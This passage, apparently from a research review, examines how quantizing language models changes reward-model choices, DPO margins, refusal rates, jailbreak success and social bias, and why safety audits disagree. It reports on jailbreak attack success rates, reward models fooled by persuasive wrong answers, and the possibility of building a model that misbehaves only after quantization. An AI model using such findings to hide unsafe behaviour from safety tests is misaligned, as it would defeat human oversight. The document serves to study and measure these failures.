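| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 42.7% | 6.6% | 0.7 (−0.5 to 1.9) |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NF4 | 47.7% | 7.1% | 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.2) |
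| Qwen3-0.6B, INT4-RTN | 65.7% | 9.6% | 1.2 (−0.4 to 2.8) |

These figures are much higher than the churn on single pairs because the winner has to stay ahead of every rival. If ten rivals each have an independent 5% chance of overtaking the winner, it is replaced 40% of the time. With ties, which are common because bf16 scores are coarse, the share of selections that differ rises to between 21% and 82%.

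Final answers change much less often because many different solutions reach the same number. This may be specific to tasks like maths. Ordinary conversation has no single final answer that two different replies could share, so the user gets a different reply. Within maths, the rate also varied with difficulty. Quantizing Llama-3.2-1B to NF4 changed the final answer on 7.2% of MATH-500 problems and 1.8% of GSM8K problems, which are easier.

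The accuracy losses in the table are small, and every interval includes zero. But five of the six estimates favour bf16, and some intervals include losses of 2 points or more, so these results don't show that the quantized models select answers equally well. In a separate test with 16 candidates on 2,319 problems, NF4 changed 104 selections from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right, a difference that chance could explain.

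Rescoring close comparisons at bf16 recovers most of the accuracy lost to quantization. With 32 candidates, INT4-RTN lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by about 1 point, and rescoring the 25% of comparisons with the smallest margins using the bf16 version recovered 0.8 points. When an 8-billion-parameter model did the rescoring, giving it the quantized model's highest-ranked candidates worked slightly better than choosing them by margin.

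### Persuasive wrong answers

Shewale and colleagues made the choice harder by having a 7-billion-parameter model write three convincing but wrong solutions to each of 1,260 maths problems. They then added one correct solution to each set and counted how often the reward model ranked a wrong one first.

| Reward model | bf16 | NF4 | INT4-RTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.9% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
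| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.8% | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.2% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | 16.0% | 14.4% | 16.5% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 9.0% | 8.3% | 10.0% |

Across the four Skywork models below 8 billion parameters, INT4-RTN caused 146 harmful changes and 54 helpful ones. The pooled difference is clear, but 81 of the 92 extra harmful changes came from the two Qwen3 models. In the two Llama models, the difference was within noise.

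NF4 made the small Skywork models easier to fool (73 harmful changes and 35 helpful) but the GRM models harder to fool (13 harmful and 41 helpful). Among the generative judges, NF4 raised the share of comparisons in which Qwen2.5-7B preferred the wrong solution from 4.9% to 5.9%, but lowered Mistral-7B's share from 10.7% to 9.0%. The format alone is therefore not enough to predict whether quantization will make a given judge easier to fool.

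The effect of quantization disappeared when Shewale and colleagues used a stronger adversary, in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the wrong solutions and only the most attractive ones were kept. Their explanation is that these solutions fooled the bf16 models too, by margins too large for rounding errors to reverse.

### Reward margins without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the trained model contains an implicit one. The reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* compares its probability under the trained model π with its probability under the model before training, π_ref:

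$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) notes. Quantization errors that affect both models' log-probabilities equally also cancel, but only if the models run at the same precision.

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) measured these implicit margins at two precisions. Yuan trained small sets of added weights on top of an NF4 version of Qwen3.5-4B, then placed the same weights on the original fp16 model. The training used a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer. The margins below are averages over eight training runs.

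| Preference pairs | Margin on NF4 | Margin on fp16 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer over a shortened one without figures or dates | 8.12 | 2.47 | 3.3 |
| Right software tool over a wrong one | 4.92 | 4.02 | 1.2 |

The preference for detailed answers looks stronger than the preference for the right tool on the NF4 model, but weaker on the fp16 model. Nearly all of the difference comes from the rejected answers. During training, the average log-probability per token of the shortened rejected answers fell by 16.2 when measured on NF4, but by only 5.0 when measured on fp16. Multiplying these drops by Yuan's β of 0.5 gives about 8.1 and 2.5, which is almost all of each margin.

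These four averages are all well above zero, and Yuan doesn't count changes of sign, so they don't show that any preference flipped. Unlike in Shewale and colleagues' comparison, the added weights had adapted to the NF4 model's rounding errors, so the fp16 model was the one they hadn't been trained with. The two measurements also used different hardware, although that alone is unlikely to explain a threefold gap. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that training on a 4-bit base can still produce a model that behaves much like one trained in bf16. But a researcher who compares the strength of two implicit preferences needs to measure both at the same precision, and should check whether their order holds at the other precision.

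## Does quantization change refusal and other safety behaviour?

In most tests, 8-bit models refuse harmful requests about as often as the originals. At 4 bits, several audits found small changes, but one reported that the refusal rate fell by up to 68 percentage points. That audit counted refusals by keyword, which exaggerated the fall, and it changed the software along with the precision.

Researchers measure refusal rates by searching each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or by using another language model to classify it as a refusal or not. Some audits instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

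### Good writing, fewer refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a developer can skip safety tests if a quantized model still writes well. The study covers 51 versions of six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. Forty are in GGUF format, from 16 bits down to 2, and the other 11 are in 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. Kadadekar measured quality mainly with BERTScore, which compares an output's meaning with a reference answer's. The refusal test used about 220 harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

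In ten of the 51 combinations, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 points while quality either improved or dropped by at most about 2 points. Seven of the ten were AWQ or GPTQ copies, and the other three were 2-bit or 3-bit GGUF copies. For copies in the 4-bit GGUF format Q4_K_M, the refusal rate never changed by more than 3 points when a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the answers.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a longer report on the same 51 combinations, shows that the falls of 11 to 68 points come from a keyword search. The search looks for about 15 phrases and misses some contractions and hedged refusals, according to Banterhearts' companion *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026). The table compares the two ways of counting refusals for some of the copies.

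| Copy | BERTScore change (points) | Refusals by keyword, original → copy | Refusals by judge, original → copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q4_K_M | +1.9 | 93.6% → 90.5% | 100% → 99.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q2_K | −9.6 | 93.6% → 36.8% | 100% → 97.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | 93.6% → 31.8% | 100% → 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | 93.6% → 25.5% | 100% → 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | 76.4% → 53.6% | 100% → 77.3% |
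| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | 76.4% → 55.5% | 100% → 78.2% |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | 58.6% → 3.2% | 70.0% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPTQ | −13.0 | 84.1% → 36.4% | 91.8% → 62.3% |

The 2-bit Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell 57 points when measured by the keyword detector but only 2 when measured by the judge, probably because the model still refused but in words the detector didn't recognise. Even before 4-bit quantization, the detector classed only 24% of Mistral-7B's answers as refusals, while the judge classed 91% as refusals. For the three GGUF copies among the ten, the refusal rate measured by the judge fell only 4 to 8 points, below the 10-point threshold Kadadekar had set for a dangerous loss.

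Kadadekar also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched Gemma's on 90% of them, and all ten combinations kept their classification. The unchanged classifications are only weak support, because they depend on keyword counts, which a new judge doesn't change. But the wording of refusals can't explain the whole drop, because judged refusal rates still fell by 16 to 44 points in the AWQ and GPTQ copies of the four smallest models.

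### Precision or software?

All the GGUF models ran in Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in Hugging Face Transformers. Kadadekar compared the AWQ and GPTQ copies with originals running in Ollama, so each of these 11 comparisons changed the software as well as the precision. For the two largest models, the "original" was an 8-bit GGUF version because Ollama offered no 16-bit one.

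Software can affect refusals through the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) note in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* that departing from the template used in safety training can make a model produce unsafe text. Banterhearts lists each model's own template for both programs, but the programs may still have applied it differently, for example by adding different default instructions.

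The quality scores are also evidence that something besides rounding changed. Llama-3.2-1B gained 8 points of BERTScore in both formats, and 26 to 27 points of ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an output shares with the reference. Rounding errors are unlikely to bring the outputs that much closer to the references. A change in the style or length of the answers is a more plausible explanation, and a different checkpoint, template or runtime could have caused it. Banterhearts attributes the gain to the model complying with harmful requests instead of refusing briefly, which can't be right because the quality test used different prompts, such as requests for summaries.

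AWQ and GPTQ also changed quality by almost the same amount in the smallest models. BERTScore rose by 8.3 points under AWQ and 8.5 under GPTQ in Llama-3.2-1B, and fell by 13.7 and 13.0 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two methods round weights differently, but both quantized copies ran in Transformers, so the shared software may explain the similar changes. It can't easily explain why Qwen2.5-1.5B's judged refusal rate fell by 16 points under AWQ and 30 under GPTQ, so the quantizer probably matters too.

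Kadadekar did compare refusal directions using the same software, Transformers, for both versions of each model, and the cosine similarity was above 0.97 for every quantized copy. Similar directions don't guarantee similar refusal rates, but the 16-bit models were already loaded in Transformers, so having them answer the same harmful requests there would have separated the effect of software from that of quantization. Kadadekar lists model size, the use of language models as judges and the narrow range of tests as limitations, but not the difference in software. Banterhearts does acknowledge that this difference may have contributed.

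The same problem affects a warning score that Kadadekar proposes. Copies that refused less also began their refusals in more varied ways, so the score tracks changes in how refusals begin and how long they are. It flagged all ten dangerous combinations and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized or lower-precision versions. It flagged all 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. But Kadadekar chose the cut-offs using these same models, and new software that only changed the wording of refusals would also raise the score.

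Kadadekar's main conclusion, that quality scores can't replace a safety test, depends less on the disputed comparisons. For all 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Mixed signs would be common even if quality and safety were unrelated, since six random signs all agree only about 3% of the time. A developer therefore can't use a quality score to predict whether refusals have changed.

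### Smaller changes in other audits

An easy refusal test can miss a loss of safety. Llama-3.2-3B refused every request in the judged test at every GGUF precision, so its refusals could have weakened without changing the score. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder set of 1,067 questions. The judge was Gemma 2 27B, which agreed with human experts on 92% of answers. The table shows the share of safe answers. QUIK keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision, while QUIP# and AQLM round groups of weights to codebook entries.

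| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| 2-bit QUIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. With this many questions, chance can produce a difference of about 3 points between two versions, so AWQ's effect on Mistral is unclear, but QUIK's 8-point fall is larger than chance would explain. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* reports that an expanded version of the audit, covering 66 quantized variants, again found no method that was consistently safest.

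Kharinaev and colleagues also show that a multiple-choice safety test can miss a rise in unsafe answers. Human experts rated 37% of answers unsafe for a Llama model with its refusal direction removed, compared with 7% for the original. Yet both models scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. A quantized model could similarly keep its score on such a test while refusing far less often.

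Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, collected about 322,000 responses from nine models at fp16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ, using six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six language models judged the responses. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. Safety declined most clearly in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where the attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

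Prasad and Pal also asked whether quantization and high temperature worsen each other's effects. The combined effect was usually no larger than the sum of the separate ones. Temperature affected the consistency of a model's decisions more than its average safety. At temperature 1, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53% in the most vulnerable case, even though average attack success changed only modestly.

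In *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was about 13 points higher after 4-bit AWQ, rising from 29.8% to 42.4% under sampling settings that make attacks more likely to succeed. The damage looks much greater in the paper because it reports a full-precision rate of 0.3%, measured without those settings. An 8-bit copy reached 39.1%, about three-quarters of the 13-point increase. Since 8-bit rounding errors are much smaller than 4-bit ones, this suggests that part of the increase had another cause, such as random sampling.

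The other three methods in *Q-resafe* fine-tune the model as they quantize it, and the choice of training examples affected safety far more than the number of bits did. The table gives the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Method | Harmless examples, 8-bit / 4-bit | Harmful examples, 8-bit / 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% / 18.5% | 75.3% / 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% / 16.9% | 65.4% / 71.2% |
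| QLoRA | 41.7% / 42.3% | 83.2% / 85.3% |

With harmless examples, going from 8 to 4 bits added less than 2 points, while switching to harmful examples added more than 40. These results mainly measure the effect of fine-tuning, which also did more damage than quantization in Duan's tests of frozen probes. Chen and colleagues propose a repair that adjusts a small set of safety-related weights, using the original model's answers as a guide.

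Many servers quantize the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, as well as the model's weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports tests of cache quantization on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals although its perplexity rose by only 3%, and the number of bits at which refusals collapsed varied widely between model families. An auditor who reports a refusal rate should therefore record the precision of both the cache and the weights.

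None of these audits tested a model designed to misbehave. A developer can build one that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization, so a safety test of the original can't rule out problems in the quantized copy.

### Individual decisions change more than the average

Refusal decisions can change even when precision does not. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that when the same harmful prompts were rerun with different random seeds, 5.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's decisions flipped at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Quantizing to 8 bits can have a similar effect. In Kaya's tests of three small models, reported in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, 8-bit copies changed the judged label on 3% to 10% of prompts when the researcher supplied the start of a compliant reply, but the overall rate of harmful answers did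 not shift detectably. Noise alone can therefore flip several percent of refusal decisions.

The independent researcher who tested frozen probes on Qwen3-4B in August 2026 also measured whether quantization changed how often the model ended conversations. The researcher gave the model a tool for ending the conversation and ran 154 scenarios, ranging from mild to strongly unpleasant, ten times each at every precision. Exits counted only if the model was refusing a request or avoiding the interaction. The preregistered main test found no significant change. The exit rate fell by about 1 percentage point at 8 bits and by less than half a point at 4 bits. But the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 13 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a moderate change.

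The model's behaviour in individual scenarios did change at 4 bits. The researcher classed a scenario as an exit if the model left in more than half of its ten runs. Between bf16 and 4 bits, 31.8% of scenarios changed class, compared with 12.6% expected from random sampling alone. At 8 bits, the number of changes was consistent with chance.

In a second test in the same study, a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers. A language model rated the frustration in the replies from 0 to 10, and the average was 0.9 points higher at 4 bits. The increase remained after the researcher controlled for length and repetition. This was a secondary measure with only 60 scenarios, so the test needs repeating. The ratings cover only what the model writes and don't show whether it feels anything.

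The researcher also tested SmolLM3-3B, the model whose attack success rate nearly doubled under AWQ in Prasad and Pal's audit. 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization raised its exit rate by 6 points, but 4-bit AWQ did not change it significantly. The two AWQ results are compatible because the exit test measured whether the model ends a conversation, while the audit measured whether it resists attacks. The AWQ copies may also have differed, since the one in the exit test had lower perplexity than the bf16 original.

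### Bias that cancels out in the average

The largest study of changes in individual answers concerns social bias. Hua and colleagues tested ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and five quantized versions of each, using 13 datasets and 5.1 million responses. Most of the datasets offer a fixed set of answers, and for these the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option. In one such dataset, the questions give too little information to decide between two people, so the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell.

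On two of the fixed-answer datasets, 13% to 14% of answers flipped even where the overall bias score didn't change significantly. The highest figure, 21%, comes from a dataset of five-turn conversations in which the model writes its own replies. That figure is less certain because small differences can grow from turn to turn, and because Llama Guard 3, the classifier that labelled the replies, makes mistakes. On two other free-text datasets, only 40% to 55% of the changes Llama Guard 3 flagged were correct.

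Quantization was more likely to flip answers that the model was uncertain about at full precision. Hua and colleagues measured this uncertainty with entropy, scaled from 0 when the model is sure of one option to 1 when all options are equally likely. Answers with entropy above 0.66 flipped 10% to 20% of the time, while those below 0.33 flipped less than 2% of the time on most datasets. Overall, uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip. This matches the pattern in reward models, where close preferences flip most easily. When they trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more answers flipped, although the training may also have changed other things.

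With 8-bit weights, about 2% of the overall bias measures changed significantly, compared with 9% to 13% for the four 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable, whereas the larger reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested were. Significant increases and decreases in bias were about equally common, so quantization did not make models more biased in general. It could still change how models ranked against each other. On the conversation dataset, 4-bit rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B from fifth least biased to first, and Llama-3.2-1B from second to fourth.

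An average over all questions can also hide changes for particular groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% while those about men rose by 7%. Hua and colleagues also describe changes of −14.1% and +18.6% as occurring in the same model, but in their detailed results the first comes from Qwen2.5-14B under GPTQ and the second from Qwen2.5-0.5B under round-to-nearest. The gap within a single model is therefore smaller than the 33 points they report, but it is still large enough that anyone studying bias against a particular group should compare that group's results before and after quantization.

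## Why do safety audits of quantized models disagree?

Kadadekar found large drops in refusal in AWQ and GPTQ copies, while Prasad and Pal found that most 4-bit copies resist attacks as well as their originals or better. The audits disagree partly because two 4-bit copies of the same model can have different rounding errors and behave differently. The rest of the disagreement comes from differences in judges and prompts, and from samples that are too small.

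There are two hypotheses about how quantization changes refusal. The first is that any large enough change to the weights alters how often a model refuses, and that whether it refuses more or less depends on the model. Audits would then disagree because they test different models. The second is that the direction of the change depends on the particular rounding errors, so one 4-bit copy of a model could refuse more than the original and another could refuse less.

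The main test of these hypotheses is Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a preregistered study from November 2026. It covers Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The models always generated the most probable token, and replies were capped at 128 tokens. The main 4-bit format was round-to-nearest with groups of 64 weights, the default in mlx-lm.

### The 8-bit control

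Kaya first measured how many labels change when quantization does almost no damage. Each model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to continue. These tokens were the same for every copy of a model. A larger chat model then judged whether the continuation did what the request asked.

Rerunning the bf16 Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on 100 prompts gave identical text every time. The 8-bit copies predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but they rewrote most replies:

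| Model | 8-bit replies identical to bf16 | Labels changed at 8 bits | Shift in harmful replies at 8 bits (points) | Labels changed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% |

None of the 8-bit shifts differs detectably from zero, so a changed label on one prompt is not evidence that quantization made a model more or less safe. The supplied opening leaves many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where one different early word can change which the model does.

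Random sampling has a similar effect. When Kaya sampled replies, the labels from two runs of the same bf16 Llama differed on 18.9% of prompts, about as often as the labels from a bf16 run and a 4-bit run (19.4%).

Other 8-bit methods may have larger effects. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with under 2 billion parameters using LLM.int8(), which rounds activations as well as weights. SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate on harmful requests was about 10 percentage points higher at 8 bits than at fp16. Shuffling the prompts into different batches changed 35 of the model's 520 labels at 8 bits but only one at fp16. Refusals increased at 8 bits with both prompt orders.

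### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested the 4-bit copies in two settings. One used the supplied opening. In the other, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and began their own replies. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of replies the judge rated harmful or compliant.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
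| Jailbreaks, no opening | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these shifts are significant after correction. Qwen2.5-3B continued a supplied opening into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks, down from 45.0%.

In an exploratory comparison, Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while its refusals of ordinary safe requests hardly changed. So it had not become better at recognising harm. General damage to the model doesn't explain the shift either, because Llama's text prediction worsened least of the three models.

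### Replacing the rounding error

To separate the two hypotheses, Kaya built models whose weights contain an error as large as the rounding error but with a different pattern. To illustrate, the four weights from the first rounding example have rounding errors of 0, +0.01, −0.02 and −0.04 at a step of 0.1.

| Version | Weights |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, −0.31, 0.12, 0.04 |
| Rounded | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0 |
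| Errors mirrored | 0.70, −0.32, 0.14, 0.08 |
| Errors shuffled (one possible order) | 0.66, −0.31, 0.13, 0.02 |
| Errors halved | 0.70, −0.305, 0.11, 0.02 |

Another version replaces the rounding errors with Gaussian noise of the same overall size. If the model tends to shift in one direction whatever the error, the shuffled, Gaussian and mirrored errors should all move its behaviour in the same direction as real rounding. If the shift depends on the specific rounding error, the shifts from shuffled and Gaussian errors should average close to zero, and the mirrored error should reverse the shift. Scaling the error shows whether the shift grows with it.

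| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error added to bf16 weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
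| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random versions average +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. The mirrored errors move the estimates in the opposite direction. Neither mirrored result is significant alone, but each differs clearly from the real copy's result. The shift also grows roughly in proportion to the error. Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding error.

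The Qwen results fit this conclusion well. Llama may also have a partial lean. Averaging its real and mirrored shifts cancels any effect that reverses with the error, and leaves −3.3 points, about a third of the real shift. The shuffled errors also produce an average shift of −4.8 points. Shuffling keeps the same error values within each group of 64 weights, so it may preserve some property of rounding that Gaussian noise does not.

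The experiment provides less evidence that real rounding errors are worse than random ones. One Gaussian version made Llama 6.5 points more compliant, so a random error can cause a substantial shift too. The real error had the largest effect of the seven in both models, but even a random error would have a one-in-seven chance of ranking first in each model. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where a shift had already appeared, which makes an extreme result more likely.

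Checking a quantized copy only by its perplexity can miss changes in how it responds to jailbreaks. The half-size error raised Llama's perplexity on the original model's harmless replies by only about 0.5%, but it lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points.

### Different results at the same number of bits

If the particular quantization error matters, formats of similar size should give different results, and they did. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format. Kaya compared a Q4_K_M model with a bf16 model and ran both in the same software, llama.cpp.

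| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's, but the changes cancelled out, so it had no significant overall effect on either model. Its extra half-bit per weight doesn't explain this result, because round-to-nearest with groups of 32 also takes 5 bits per weight and still raised Qwen's harmful replies by 4.1 points.

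Damage to text prediction doesn't predict the shift either. MXFP4 damaged it most in all three models. On harmless prompts, the MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end 10.5% of its replies and instead invented the user's next message, but its harmful replies did not increase.

The Llama column is harder to explain if the change in compliance depends only on the particular rounding error. MXFP4's rounding error is almost perpendicular to that of round-to-nearest (a cosine of 0.07), yet both made Llama comply less, and so did GPTQ. This could be a coincidence, but it could also happen if Llama had some tendency to comply less under quantization, whatever the error.

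Two audits can disagree even when the model and format name are the same. In Kadadekar's audit, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused over 20 points less often. In Kaya's audit, the AWQ copy showed no clear change, and the GPTQ copy complied less. The two audits used different prompts and builds, and Kadadekar's comparison also changed the software.

Changing the software probably flips fewer decisions than 4-bit rounding does. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested this on two models that choose among fixed options. The share of decisions that changed was at least 5 percentage points higher with the 4-bit copies than with switching programs, restarting them or changing the batch. But a fixed-choice test doesn't measure how chat templates and default instructions affect written replies.

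### Movement along the refusal direction

Quantization leaves the refusal direction nearly unchanged, but it can still move a model's activations along that direction. Kaya measured how far along this direction the activations were just before each model began to generate text. A lower value should mean less refusal.

With an opening supplied, 4-bit rounding lowered Qwen's average by 0.80, which fits its rise in harmful replies. But one Gaussian version lowered it by 0.66 and MXFP4 by 0.61, and neither made Qwen significantly more harmful. On jailbreaks without an opening, the ordinary 4-bit copy's average moved further, by 1.42, but its compliance did not detectably change. Across 15 versions of Qwen, the correlation between movement in the average and behaviour was not significant (−0.44).

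Llama's correlation was a little stronger, at −0.54 across 14 versions. Its average activation rose by 0.13 at 4 bits, as expected for a model that refuses more. Doubling the error made the model refuse even more, but moved the activations 0.33 in the opposite direction.

The match is probably poor partly because the average doesn't show how many prompts are near the point where the model switches from refusing to complying. If most are far from it, a large movement changes few decisions. The measurement also covers only one direction at one moment, while the judge scores everything the model writes afterwards.

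### Which refusals break

A refusal margin is how strongly a model favours refusing over complying. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen models and found, in Kaya's account, that quantization shrinks decision margins instead of adding random noise, and affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* describes the shrinkage Wu et al. propose as roughly linear, which resembles the line *m*′ = *cm* + *b* fitted to reward margins.

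Shrinking the margin doesn't reverse any decision by itself, but a nonzero *b* can. If *c* is 0.8 and *b* is −0.3, a margin of 0.2 becomes −0.14, so the model complies instead of refusing. A margin of −0.2 becomes −0.46, and the model still complies. A negative *b* can therefore only turn refusals into compliance, and a positive *b* can only do the reverse. The sign of *b* could depend on the particular rounding error, which would fit Kaya's mirrored results.

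Felicio found that the gap between the top two tokens in close calls grows about as often as it shrinks. This finding and Wu and colleagues' can both be right, because multiplying by 0.8 reduces a gap of 10 by 2 but a gap of 0.2 by only 0.04, a change that other errors easily hide. Felicio also found that standard compression methods and Gaussian weight noise change about as many next-token choices when they alter the model's probabilities by the same amount. So the number of changed choices can match what random noise would produce even when their net direction depends on the particular error.

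Razan and Shivam (2026) compared real 4-bit errors with random weight noise, using the margin at the first token of a reply. According to Kaya, the noise model predicted too few flips, and the refusals that broke were the ones that were weakest at full precision. The Gaussian flip formula for reward models also predicts that close decisions are the most likely to flip, but it usually predicted too many flips.

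If quantization breaks weakly held refusals first, an audit's result depends on how many of its prompts the model refuses only weakly. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* suggests a possible reason why models differ. If a single layer decides most of a model's refusals, their margins may be similar. Small errors would then flip almost none of them, but an error large enough to flip one could flip many others. This argument is heuristic and concerns errors in the KV cache.

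### Judges and cut-off replies

The size of a measured shift depends on who or what labels the replies, even when the quantized copy and the prompts are the same. In Qwen's supplied-opening test, the rise was 6.2 points with Kaya's main judge, 11.0 with Llama Guard 3, and 19.4 with human labels.

The human figure is the least precise, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points. Kaya, the only annotator, labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's two labels differed. Only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 of them, and only the bf16 reply in nine, a net difference that adds 4.4 points to the estimate. The other 15 points come from small samples of the remaining pairs. Kaya labelled 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge found neither reply harmful, so each labelled pair represents about 16 prompts and can move the estimate by 2.8 points. Five or six pairs could account for most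 of the reported shift.

Cut-off replies explain much of the disagreement between the labels. About 85% of the 4-bit Qwen's replies reached the 128-token limit, and many began with a refusal-like preamble, started to comply and then stopped. The judge tended to require harmful content in the reply itself, whereas Kaya counted a reply that had clearly begun to deliver it. They disagreed on 27.9% of cut-off replies and 12.9% of finished ones. The token limit doesn't seem to have caused the shift, because tripling it on 150 prompts gave a shift of +6.0 points instead of +4.0.

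Abbas and colleagues work out when a faulty detector can create an effect. Let π be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that the detector recognises, and *t* the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. With subscripts f for the fp16 model and q for the quantized one, the measured change is

$$(s_f+t_f-1)(\pi_q-\pi_f)+(s_q-s_f)\pi_q-(t_q-t_f)(1-\pi_q)$$

If the detector is equally accurate on both models, the last two terms vanish, leaving only the true change, usually made smaller. Suppose instead that both models refuse 90% of requests, but the detector recognises 95% of the original's refusals and only 80% of the copy's, because the copy words them differently. With no false alarms, the measured refusal rate falls from 85.5% to 72%, although the true rate is the same for both models.

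Keyword searches are especially prone to this. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142* reports that the search and the judge differed by more than 20 points on 23 of the 51 versions in Kadadekar's audit. Abbas and colleagues' first keyword detector missed every refusal in which one model family used a curly apostrophe, as well as refusals that came after a long preamble.

After the detector was fixed, the measured drop in refusals depended much less on how refusals were counted. Across the eight models under NF4, refusals fell by 4.7 points with keyword matching, 4.2 points with the WildGuard classifier, and 3.6 points after correction with human labels. Harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points, because some of the lost refusals became harmless replies and others were detector errors. The human correction rests on 90 labelled replies to harmful prompts and assumes that the detectors' errors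 don't depend on the model's numerical precision. Even a fairly small dependence could account for the entire rise in harmful compliance.

### Prompts and sample size

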